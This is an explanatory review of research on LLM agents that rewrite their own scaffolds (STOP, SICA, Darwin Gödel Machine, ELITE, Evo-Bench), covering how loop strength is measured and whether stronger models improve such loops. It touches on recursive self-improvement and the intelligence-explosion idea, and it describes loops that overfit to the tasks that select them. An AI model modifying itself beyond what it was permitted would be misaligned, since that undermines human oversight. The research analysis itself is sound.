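# Do self-improvement loops get stronger as base language models improve?

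## How an agent rewrites its own scaffold, and how to measure the gain

A large language model on its own only produces text. To make it do a job, such as fixing a bug in a program, developers surround it with software that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. The model and this software together make up an agent. Because the software is ordinary code, which language models can write, researchers have built agents that rewrite their own software, test the new version and repeat, a cycle called a self-improvement loop.

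*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) provided an early result suggesting that these loops get stronger as the models inside them improve. Its loop improved performance with GPT-4 but reduced it with the weaker GPT-3.5. If the pattern is general, the modest results of today's loops are a poor guide to how the same loops will perform with next year's models. But if better models need less help from the software around them, the loops could matter less with each generation.

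The idea of a self-improving machine predates language models. In a mid-1960s essay, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design more capable successors and the "intelligence explosion" that might follow. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea as the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test, making the change and then scoring the new version.

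### The model and its scaffold

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), represents an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ). Here θ is the base model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that determines what happens when. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a harness.

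These loops change the scaffold Σ but leave the model's weights θ fixed, or "frozen". Given the same input, the model is as likely to produce any particular answer after fifty rounds as it was before the first. The loop can change which inputs the model receives, how often the agent calls it, what the tools do with its output, and which of several attempts the agent submits. Because the weights don't change, Zelikman and colleagues did not call their system full recursive self-improvement, the term for improvement that also makes a system better at producing further improvement.

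Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare a fixed model with a changing scaffold to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while his workshop changes. Better tools extend what the hands can do, up to a point. The researchers assume that each base model has a performance ceiling that no scaffold it builds can exceed. Even if this assumption holds, the ceiling may be far above where an agent starts. They propose an experiment to measure how much a scaffold can improve a fixed model's performance, but have not run it.

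Changing the scaffold can certainly improve an agent's results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison of five scaffolds around one fixed model, in which the best and worst scores were 27.4 percentage points apart. It also cites ten runs of a single unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, in which scores differed by up to 6 points. Most comparisons run each scaffold only once, so a difference of a few points may be luck. In the paper's own experiments, whether a scaffold helped or hurt depended on the model.

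The benefit also depends on whether the scaffold removes a limit the model is hitting. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a scaffold that shortens old search results and command output as the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up. The gains were large when space in the window was tight, but with ample space, results on two of the three benchmarks were close to those of the ordinary scaffold.

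### One round of the loop

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a fairly simple loop called SICA. The starting agent can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, and pass parts of a job to helper agents. Most of it runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one helper uses o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

In each round, the agent first attempts a set of tasks, including 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A fixed program records its score, running time and cost, and combines them into one number, with half the weight on the score and a quarter each on cost and time. The best version so far then looks through an archive of earlier versions and their results, picks something to improve in its own code, and writes the change. In the published run, for example, the starting agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, which was slow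 and used many tokens. It soon wrote an editing tool that changes only the relevant lines.

The new version then attempts the same tasks. If it outperforms every earlier version, it edits its own code in the next round. Otherwise, it stays in the archive, and the next round starts from the best earlier version.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model calls, the score on the 50 bugs rose from 17% to a best of 53%. The rise was uneven: round 4 reached 38%, but rounds 8 and 13 both scored 27%, the latter just before the best result. On 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 7 points (one standard deviation), so many of the smaller changes can't be distinguished from noise. The overall rise is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from a single run that used the same tasks to guide the agent's changes and to measure the gain.

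In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes one new feature, and then receives that proposal as a coding task. Every version that runs and can still edit code enters an archive. The system picks the next parent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants, so a mediocre version can still become the ancestor of a good one. After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%.

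### Where the strength of the model could matter

A stronger base model could affect how an agent writes changes to its scaffold, uses them, chooses among them, and builds later changes on earlier ones. There is no reason to expect the same effect on all four.

The editor, the model that proposes and codes the changes, has to work out from long logs why an agent failed, then alter a working program without breaking it. Robeyns and colleagues note that much smaller models could run their starting agent and solve many of the benchmark tasks, but that the self-editing task needs a powerful one. A bad edit can make an agent much worse. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a system called ELITE wrote seven separate changes to the same agent, which solved 60% of its test tasks before the changes. Six of the changed agents scored between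 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%.

The solver, the model that does the tasks inside the scaffold, has to use the changes. A new tool does nothing for a solver that never calls it or calls it badly, which favors strong models. But a strong model may not need the tool. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the loop added very little, since o3-mini already scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science without any scaffold. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that some of the reasoning aids the loop created interfered with a model already trained to reason.

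The selection step scores the changed scaffolds and decides which to keep. SICA does this with a formula, and *Self-Harness* (2026) uses a rule that rejects a change if it helps on one set of tasks but hurts on another. The model's strength doesn't directly affect either method. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) instead uses a judge model to compare the code of two agents at a time, which saves on expensive test runs. ELITE uses no task scores at all. Its base model reads the seven changed programs, picks out the features that fit together and writes them into one new agent. A fixed set of checks then confirms that the agent runs. ELITE finished at 85.6% with these checks and at 59.4% without them, slightly below where it started.

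A loop could become recursive if earlier changes help the agent make later ones. A better file editor, for example, helps an agent fix other people's bugs and should also help it make the next change to its own code. Zhang and colleagues make the key assumption that agents with higher scores on coding tasks will also be better at modifying themselves. This is plausible for coding agents, but a benchmark score does not test it directly.

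One model may fill all these roles, or different models may share them. In ELITE the same model edits, solves and chooses. The Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everything on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, Sonnet wrote the changes and o3-mini solved the tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a setup that fully separates the roles. A coding agent revises the scaffold of a solver that stays fixed, and validation scores determine which revision to use. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had large models such as GPT-6 Astra improve agents built on much smaller ones, though the large models could retrain the small model as well as rewrite its scaffold.

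If one model is both editor and solver, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 strengthens both roles at once. If the gain grows, we can only tell which role was responsible by running experiments that vary one and hold the other constant.

### Four ways to measure the strength of a loop

Loop strength is how much improvement a loop produces. There are at least four reasonable ways to measure it, and they can rank the same loops differently.

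The simplest measure is points gained, the score after the loop minus the score before. It penalizes agents that start high, since an agent at 90% cannot gain more than 10 points. Some papers instead report relative gain, which favors agents that start low, since going from 5% to 10% counts as a 100% improvement. In *Self-Harness*, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the largest relative gain, 132%, but GLM-5 had the largest gain in points, rising from 44.4% to 85.0% on the same benchmark.

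Another option is the share of headroom closed, where headroom is the distance between the starting score and the best possible score:

(after − before) / (maximum − before)

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE with three base models and tested each on the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software jobs. The figures below are based on their scores, with 100% as the maximum.

| Base model | Before | After | Points gained | Headroom closed |
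|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 33.3% | 45.6% | 12.3 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 85.6% | 25.6 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 83.3% | 11.7 | 41% |

The loop gained about as many points with Qwen as with Opus, but it closed more than twice as large a share of the headroom with Opus. Neither measure rises steadily with the starting score. The comparison is also confounded because the Opus agent started from a different, more established scaffold.

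The choice of maximum score can also change the measured gain. Some benchmarks contain tasks that no agent could pass, so using 100% as the maximum overstates the room for improvement. Xiao and colleagues use a reference system's score instead. GPT-6 Astra closed an average of 83% of the gap to the reference system across five benchmarks. On one of these, AppWorld, its agent outscored the reference system and so closed more than 100% of the gap.

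Both measures should be taken on held-out tasks, ones that played no part in making or choosing the changes, because a loop that keeps whatever scores best on a set of tasks will tend to fit that particular set. When Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its agents gained 26.7 points on the tasks that guided the search, but lost 0.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 points on Polyglot, neither of which had guided it.

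Neither points nor headroom shows whether self-improvement was the cause. Any search that tries enough changes will find some that score better, even if the searcher never improves. Noise in the scores can also make useless changes look like improvements. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate what happens when a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts each one that scores above the current version. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop will accept about four changes and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, although its expected gain on fresh tasks is zero.

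A stricter measure is therefore the gain over a search that uses the same compute but never changes the improver, meaning the editor and the scaffold it works in. With frozen weights, only that scaffold can improve. In the control run, the original agent writes every change, and its changes accumulate in the solver's scaffold but not in its own. *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes a control of this type, and the full system beat it. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the improver fixed under the same search settings lowered the final score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with DeepSeek. These differences are small compared with the 6-point spread between reruns of an unchanged agent, although they are averages over several agents and so somewhat less noisy.

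The equal-cost condition matters because systems with similar scores can differ widely in cost. ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both run with DeepSeek, ended within about a point of each other on the Pro tasks, but ELITE cost about $8 to run and the Darwin Gödel Machine about $45. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement and found that only 33 compared the loop with an alternative on a matched budget.

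The last measure, the round-to-round ratio, is the gain in one round divided by the gain in the round before. If a loop gains 10 points in its first round and has a constant ratio of 0.5, its gains run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20 points. In general, a first gain g and a constant ratio r below 1 lead to a total of g / (1 − r). If a better model gains 14 points in the first round with the same ratio, the total approaches 28. The second loop is stronger by any ordinary standard, but both level off, and each makes more than 90% of its total gain in the first four rounds.

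A higher ratio would change more than a higher first gain. With a first gain of 10 and a ratio of 0.75, the total approaches 40. At a ratio of 1, the gains stay the same size, and above 1, each gain is larger than the last, which is the pattern closest to Good's explosion. Better models can therefore make loops stronger without producing anything like an explosion, depending on whether they raise the first gain or the ratio.

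The ratio is hard to measure with a benchmark. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that if scores cannot exceed 100%, an agent that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 more points, so its gains must eventually shrink toward zero. This would be true however good the agent was at improving itself. For example, an agent that goes from 60% to 80%, then 90%, then 95% has a ratio of 0.5 in points and seems to be slowing, even though it closes half of the remaining gap to 100% each time.

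Gains in real runs are less regular. In one ELITE run with DeepSeek, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5.0 points. Progress slowed even relative to the remaining headroom, since the first update closed 54% of it and the next four together closed 27% of what was left. With Claude Opus 5.5, the first accepted update added less than 2 points, and later ones brought most of the gain. But that first gain is only one extra task solved out of 60, so a ratio that divides by it means very little. Xiao and colleagues found a more consistent pattern across their runs, in which the first candidate typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain. If the gains fell by a constant factor, each would be about 0.25 times the one before. The true ratio is probably higher, because a great deal of work goes into a first candidate before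 anyone scores it.

As a loop runs, both the improver and the agent it is trying to improve change. Chen and colleagues point out that gains can shrink because the easy improvements are gone, even while the improver gets better, and can grow even if the improver has not changed. Running the same loop for more rounds will not show whether a change in gains comes from the improver or the agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a definition that does not rely on the score alone. It calls an improvement recursive if the new version can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the previous version, or a larger one with the same resources.

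The most direct way to check whether an improver has got better is what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, which gives an early improver and a late one the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares what they produce. In one example they cite, from a system called MetaRSI, the later improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Of the 26 studies in their audit that claim to have produced a better improver, four ran a comparison of this kind.

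## The self-taught optimizer: gains with GPT-4, losses with GPT-3.5

The first version of STOP, released in October 2023, was much simpler than SICA or the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a Python program of about twenty lines that prompts a language model to improve a piece of code, then gave the program its own source code to improve. This version had no archive of earlier versions and no tools for navigating a codebase.

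### An improver that rewrites itself

The paper calls a program of this kind an improver. An improver I takes a utility function u, which scores solutions, a current solution s, and a language model L. It returns a new solution

s′ = I(u, s, L)

that should score higher than s. The solutions are themselves programs. If the task is to divide a network into two parts, for instance, s is a program that divides networks, and u runs it on several networks and scores the results.

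To improve an improver, STOP needs a way to score one. It uses the meta-utility û, which is the average score that an improver achieves over a set D of tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Writing a better improver is then a task like any other, with û as the scoring function and the current improver's code as the starting solution. An improver can therefore work on itself:

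Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the first round, the seed improver I₀ prompts the model for rewrites of I₀, scores each with û, and returns the best as I₁. In the second round, I₁ does the same to its own code, using whatever search method the first rewrite introduced.

The seed improver makes a single request to the model, giving it the current solution and the scoring function's code and asking for an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial". The model returns a batch of candidate programs, and the improver scores them and returns the best. When an improver is rewriting itself, the prompt doesn't include the underlying task, so the model can't write a solution to that task into the improver.

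The loop takes many model calls because scoring each candidate improver means running it on the tasks, which requires further calls. Each round of each run took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves task solutions, but I₁ also has to be good at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues relied on the intuition that the two skills go together, as Zhang and colleagues later did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. An appendix to the STOP paper describes a score that would cover both. The procedure repeatedly flips a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On tails, the program rewrites itself, and the new version faces the next flip. On heads, the current version works on the task, and its result is the score. With λ = 0.25, the process uses four versions on average, so it favors programs whose descendants are also good. This score takes more compute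 than û, which the experiments used.

### Results with three models

The main test was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule selects some positions in a ten-bit string, and the string's label shows whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. A program receives 100 labeled strings, about 5% of them with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new ones. Guessing gets 50% right on average. Computer scientists believe the problem is intractable for long strings, but ten bits allow only 1,024 possible rules, so a program can score nearly perfectly by checking every rule and keeping the one that best fits the examples.

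With GPT-4, the seed improver scored 61% on this task. Across five independent runs, the mean score on fresh instances rose in each of the first three rounds, although individual runs did not always improve. For comparison, Zelikman and colleagues tested a hand-written improver that repeatedly prompts the model to improve its best solution until the budget runs out. It averaged 64.2% over ten runs.

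GPT-3.5 started at 65%, higher than GPT-4, but its mean score fell as the loop ran. Only three of its 25 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%, and even those gains may be partly due to luck. The average for the hand-written improver has a margin of ±0.9 points. If that is a standard error, as in the paper's main graph, single runs of that improver typically varied by almost 3 points. With so few runs, GPT-3.5's true success rate could plausibly be from 4% to 30%. The paper gives no equivalent percentage for GPT-4.

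The final version of the paper, from 2024, added Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model. Mixtral's mean score also fell, but more gradually than GPT-3.5's, partly because it made small, mostly harmless changes, such as revising the prompt, improving the documentation and storing results for reuse.

### What GPT-4's improvers did

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, produced by four rounds on the parity problem, and ran it unchanged on five new tasks.

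| Task | Starting solution | With seed improver | With improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (building a string at a set distance from another) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities at locations) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (satisfying logical formulas) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

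The improved improver beat the seed on all five tasks, so its gains were not limited to the original problem. They ranged from 1.5 points on quadratic assignment to 53.9 on 3SAT.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect improvers to generalize. For n training tasks drawn at random, it bounds the gap between an improver's meta-utility and its expected score on new tasks from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

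ε = √((m ln k + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for every improver up to m characters long, where k is the number of possible characters. But for programs of up to 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, keeping the gap below 0.1 would take about 460,000 tasks. The experiment used five copies of one task. The evidence that the improver generalizes is therefore the table, and it covers one hand-picked improver.

GPT-4's rewrites used well-known search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps a list of the best solutions so far and tries to improve each one. Others were genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate solutions, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. Many of the genetic algorithms had little chance of succeeding because they mutated programs by changing random characters, which almost never produces working code.

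The successful improvers may have worked for simpler reasons than their designs suggest. The improver used in the transfer test, as Zelikman and colleagues print it, requests three batches of candidates, while the seed improver requests one. Each batch uses a different temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's answers are. The program also adjusts the temperatures based on the scores, but it never uses the adjusted values.

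Taking three times as many samples could explain much of the gain on 3SAT. In that task, one error or timeout reduces a candidate's whole score to zero, so the result depends heavily on whether a batch contains any working candidate. If a working candidate scores close to 100%, the seed's score of 21.2% implies that a batch has no working candidate 78.8% of the time. Three independent batches would all fail 0.788³ of the time, or 49%, giving an expected score of about 51%. The actual score was 75.1%, so on these assumptions extra samples would account for more than half of the gain. The varied temperatures or the revised prompt may also have helped.

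The paper's example of an improver after ten rounds is more elaborate. It keeps the three best solutions, switches at random between higher and lower temperatures, and stops when progress stalls. However, it writes its prompt once, before the search begins, using the original program. It never adds the three best solutions to the prompt, so the model cannot build on them. In effect, the improver samples many rewrites of the original program and returns the best.

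GPT-4 found without help that it could improve results by using more of the available budget. This gain is real but limited, since a person can get it by asking for more samples. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a recent comparison that gave the same budgets to automatic scaffold improvement and simple test-time scaling (using more computation on each answer). Scaffold improvement did not consistently perform better, and its gains carried over poorly to held-out tasks.

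The changes also tended to become less ambitious. Zelikman and colleagues observed that later rewrites mostly refined the same central idea, for example by adding a temperature schedule or extending a list of search methods. There were exceptions, such as the random switching between temperatures that first appeared in the seventh round of the ten-round example.

### How the weaker models failed

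GPT-3.5 proposed ideas similar to GPT-4's, including genetic algorithms and local search, and Zelikman and colleagues judged its ideas generally reasonable and creative. But its code was often too simple or wrong.

Some of GPT-3.5's improvers did little damage to task solutions but broke the improver itself. One strategy randomly replaces strings in a program, with a low probability for each line. If it spoiled 2% of lines, a ten-line task solution would stay intact 82% of the time, but a 60-line improver would stay intact only 30% of the time. The meta-utility tests the strategy on the short task solution, where it looks fairly safe, but the loop then applies it to the longer improver.

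Other runs got stuck. If most rewrites make task solutions worse, an improver that accidentally returns its input unchanged can have the best score in the batch. Once the loop selects it, progress ends, because it also returns its own code unchanged in every round from then on.

This failure depends on the seed improver's last step, which chooses the best new candidate without considering the current program. An improver that does nothing leaves the task at its starting score, and the seed beat that score on all five tasks in the table. If the current improver had been included in the comparison, it would usually have beaten the one that does nothing. When every new candidate is worse than the current improver, the seed still returns the best of them, so the improver gets worse. SICA avoids this by returning to its best earlier version.

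An appendix to the first version of the paper contains an earlier seed that does include the current program, but gives it a score of zero instead of its true score, so any candidate that scores above zero replaces it. GPT-4 sometimes fixed this problem itself. The ten-round improver scores the current program first and keeps it until a candidate scores higher, but the improver from the transfer test does not.

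A simple model shows how the missing comparison could turn a moderate difference in coding ability into the difference between gains and losses. Suppose that each batch has six candidates, that each candidate has a probability p of being a real improvement, and that the scores are accurate. The probability that a batch contains at least one improvement is

q = 1 − (1 − p)⁶

If a successful round adds g points and a failed round subtracts h, the expected change per round is qg − (1 − q)h. When g and h are equal, the loop gains on average only if q is above 50%, which requires p to be above about 11%, so a model with p = 5% would lose points and one with p = 20% would gain them. If the loop could keep the current improver after a failed round, the score would not change in that round, and the expected change per round would be qg. Both models would then gain, but the weaker one would gain more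 slowly.

GPT-3.5's falling average therefore reflects the selection rule as well as the model. A rule that kept the current improver unless a rewrite scored higher would probably have avoided much of the harm, though noisy scores would still let some bad rewrites through. GPT-3.5's low success rate is better evidence of a weakness in the model, because no such rule can produce good rewrites.

The chance of finding an improvement also depends on how many runs the budget allows. If the 12% success rate is accurate, ten runs would have a 72% chance of producing at least one improvement of 3% or more, though someone would still have to identify it. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that stronger scaffolds and a larger budget might, in principle, make up for some of a weaker model's limitations.

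### A minimum level of ability or a continuing trend

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) calls the comparison between models a cautionary result and concludes that a recursive structure is not enough and the base model must also be capable enough to improve the mechanism. The STOP results support this claim about a minimum level of ability, at least for this loop.

GPT-4 is the only model in the STOP experiment above the minimum capability that self-improvement requires, so the results don't show whether loops keep getting stronger as models improve further. Loop strength might continue to rise, level off soon after GPT-4, or even fall as models come to need less help from their scaffolds.

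The results also don't show how sharp the minimum is, because the experiment included no model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that research on emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, may partly explain the difference. Whether the appearance is really sudden is disputed, and the title of one paper they cite raises the possibility that these abilities are a mirage. In the model of six candidates above, a gradual rise in p can produce an abrupt switch from losses to gains, which is one reason to doubt that an ability appeared suddenly in this case.

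The results depended on more than the models' ability. Mixtral was poor at improving task solutions, but its performance declined more slowly than GPT-3.5's, partly because it attempted less. The seed's prompt discourages this caution by telling the model to be as creative as it can. The researchers chose this seed because it seemed to get the most novel rewrites out of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral therefore worked in a scaffold chosen to suit a different model, and a prompt that asked for small, safe edits might have narrowed the gap.

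GPT-3.5 had 35 points of headroom and GPT-4 had 39, so headroom can't explain why GPT-3.5's score fell and GPT-4's rose. But Zelikman and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower starting score mainly to complex solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand epochs (passes through the data). An improver that takes more samples has more chances to find a program that finishes in time, so some of GPT-4's gain may have come from correcting a problem that GPT-3.5 had less often.

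All of this evidence comes from one task, with five runs for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-3.5. The five transfer tasks add breadth, but only GPT-4 was tested on them. Zelikman and colleagues thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open-source model of the time, and hoped to learn whether it would generalize as more models reached GPT-4's level.

No one appears to have published a rerun of STOP on newer models. *Dalek*, from September 2026, still cites the original finding. Later loops do work with open-weight models. All three models in the *Self-Harness* experiments improved, including the fairly small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But that loop rejects changes that lower its scores, and its models are much better at coding than GPT-3.5, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

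Repeating the original parity experiment would reveal little today. On its first attempt, a current model would probably write a program that checks all 1,024 rules, so the seed improver would score close to 100% and the loop would have almost no room to raise the score. Measured in percentage points, the loop would lower the score with GPT-3.5, raise it with GPT-4 and barely change it with a much better model. A fair rerun would need tasks that leave every model room to improve.

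In STOP, L both rewrites the improver and writes the task solutions that determine each improver's score. A test would also need to separate these two roles, because GPT-3.5 may have written bad improvers, made poor use of decent ones, or both. The broken improvers suggest the first explanation, but the paper only gives examples and doesn't report how common they were. Because an improver takes the model as an input, researchers could check this directly by running GPT-4's improvers with GPT-3.5 as L, and GPT-3.5's improvers with GPT-4.

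## Whether stronger models write better changes

Several studies from 2026 separate the roles of solver and editor, which STOP combined. They keep the solver fixed, let different models edit its scaffold, and compare the gains. The two largest comparisons seem to disagree. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters edited about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In the other, the best editor produced more than 2.5 times the gain of the worst.

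### Small differences when editors write skills

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as editors, from Qwen3.5-9B up to Claude Opus 4.6. Each editor worked with three solvers: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 500 requests from MCP-Atlas that each take several calls to outside tools, and 86 jobs from SkillsBench, ranging from data analysis to audio production.

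The solver works through the tasks in batches. After each batch, the editor receives the logs and updates the scaffold for the next one. On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, the editor can only write skills, which are procedures the solver can load when a task needs them. On MCP-Atlas, it can also change the prompt and add to a memory, but the tools and control logic stay fixed on all three benchmarks.

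An editor's score is its gain in percentage points, averaged over the three solvers:

| Editor | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

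The best and worst editors differ by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and a different editor leads on each. The same models differ far more as solvers. With no edits, Opus 4.6 fixes 74.2% of the SWE-bench bugs and Qwen3-32B fixes 3.6%, yet their edits produced gains of 7.4 and 7.8 points.

In the SkillsBench task flink-query, a skill written by a small model helped as much as one written by a much larger model. The solver has to write a program that processes a stream of job events. Without a skill, Opus 4.6 left out the step that filters for events marking the end of a job, and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill for this kind of task, and both skills list the same five steps, including the one Opus had left out. With either skill, the Opus solver scored 1.0. It could already write the program and only needed a reminder of what to include, which the smaller model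 could provide. But since both skills led to a perfect score, this task could not have shown whether the stronger model writes better skills.

The SkillsBench differences are also small. Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Opus 4.6 is four extra passes out of 258 (86 tasks with each of three solvers). Qwen3.5-9B was the best editor for the Sonnet solver and the worst for the Opus solver, the sort of reversal that chance produces. The results rule out a large advantage for strong editors in this setup, but noise could easily hide a real difference of a point or two.

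Averaging over the three solvers also narrows the spread between editors, because a difference that appears with only one solver shrinks to a third. On SWE-bench Verified, the Opus and Sonnet solvers gained between 0 and 3.6 points whichever model did the editing, while Qwen3-235B gained between 14.3 and 19.3. But Qwen3-235B's gains don't rise with the editor's strength either. Its score rose by 17.3 points with Opus's edits, 18.1 with Qwen3.5-9B's, and 19.3 with its own.

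The scoring method may also hide some of the difference between editors. Each task is scored with the scaffold in place when the solver reaches it, before the editor has seen that task's log. This keeps the editor from tailoring its changes to the tasks used to score it, but the first batch runs on the original scaffold and the next few on a scaffold with few changes. If one editor's advantage over another grew steadily from zero to 6 points over the run, the reported difference would be 3 points.

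Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend their budget on the solver and save on the editor. They point out that the weakest of the three solvers with its best editor still scores 18.6 to 35.2 points below the strongest solver with its worst editor. Most of that gap existed before any editing, so the comparison helps developers choose models for a product but provides little evidence about whether better editors make the loop stronger.

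### Large differences from a bare start

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives editors a much bigger job. The editor can rewrite any part of the solver's scaffold, which starts as a minimal loop with one tool for running shell commands and another for finishing the task. The solver is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The editor can test up to 20 versions on 160 visible tasks, within limits of 1,000 steps and 48 hours, and then submits one version for scoring on 448 held-out tasks.

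The held-out tasks cover three domains. Search tasks require finding hard-to-find facts or answering expert-level questions, office tasks involve professional documents and spreadsheets, and general tasks are a mix of everyday agent work. Search and office tasks each count for 40% of the overall score, and general tasks for 20%. The table shows gains in points over the starting scaffold, which scored 29.7 overall.

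| Editor | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.8 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24.6 | −0.6 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 22.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
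| Gemma-4-31B | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Human-built scaffolds | 35.0 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 17.8 |

The strongest models lead in this test, but larger models don't always rank higher. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the smallest models tested, finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code.

We can't draw conclusions from differences that small, because Huang and colleagues ran each editor only once. In one run, three tests of identical code gave scores up to 2.2 points apart on the visible tasks. Noise of that size can't explain the 10-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma. But a second run of the same editor might also make different edits, and no one knows how much that would change the scores in the table. It is reassuring that GLM-5.2 beat Qwen3.7-Max as an editor with each of three different solvers.

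Other studies give mixed evidence on how much runs vary. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models build agents from scratch, three times each, and found high variance between runs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times from the same start, and the final averages were within a point of each other. Few of the agents in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* matched human-built scaffolds, and proprietary frontier models built most of those that did. That fits the Evo-Bench ranking, although the proprietary models worked in their own companies' coding tools, while the open-weight models worked in Anthropic's Claude Code.

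Search tasks account for about 8 points of the 10-point spread between Sol and Gemma in Evo-Bench. The starting scaffold had no dedicated search tool or page reader, and the solver scored only 11.7% on search tasks with it. Sol added tools for searching and fetching pages, and a cleaner that strips out scripts and styling but keeps links.

The search gains also fall into groups. Three editors gained 33 to 35 points, five gained 22 to 25, and Gemma gained 12.5. This may be because a few large components bring most of the improvement, and an editor either gets them working or doesn't.

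The office results look much more like those of Lin and colleagues. All nine editors finished within 4 points of each other, and Gemma, which ranked last overall, outscored Claude Opus 4.8. Huang and colleagues think the editors had trouble discovering the specialized procedures that office work requires. On the general tasks, three editors finished with the same scores they started with. Sol and Qwen3.7-Max beat the human-built scaffold on these tasks, but their 3.1-point lead amounts to only two of the 64 tasks.

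Overall, Sol's scaffold scored 46.3 and the human-built ones 47.5. The human side had an advantage because it used a different specialized scaffold in each domain. Sol closed 93% of the gap to the human score, Qwen3.6-27B 54% and Gemma 35%. But Huang and colleagues describe core parts of Sol's scaffold as primitive, including a passive planner and a checker that lets almost everything through, so a better editor could probably have improved it further.

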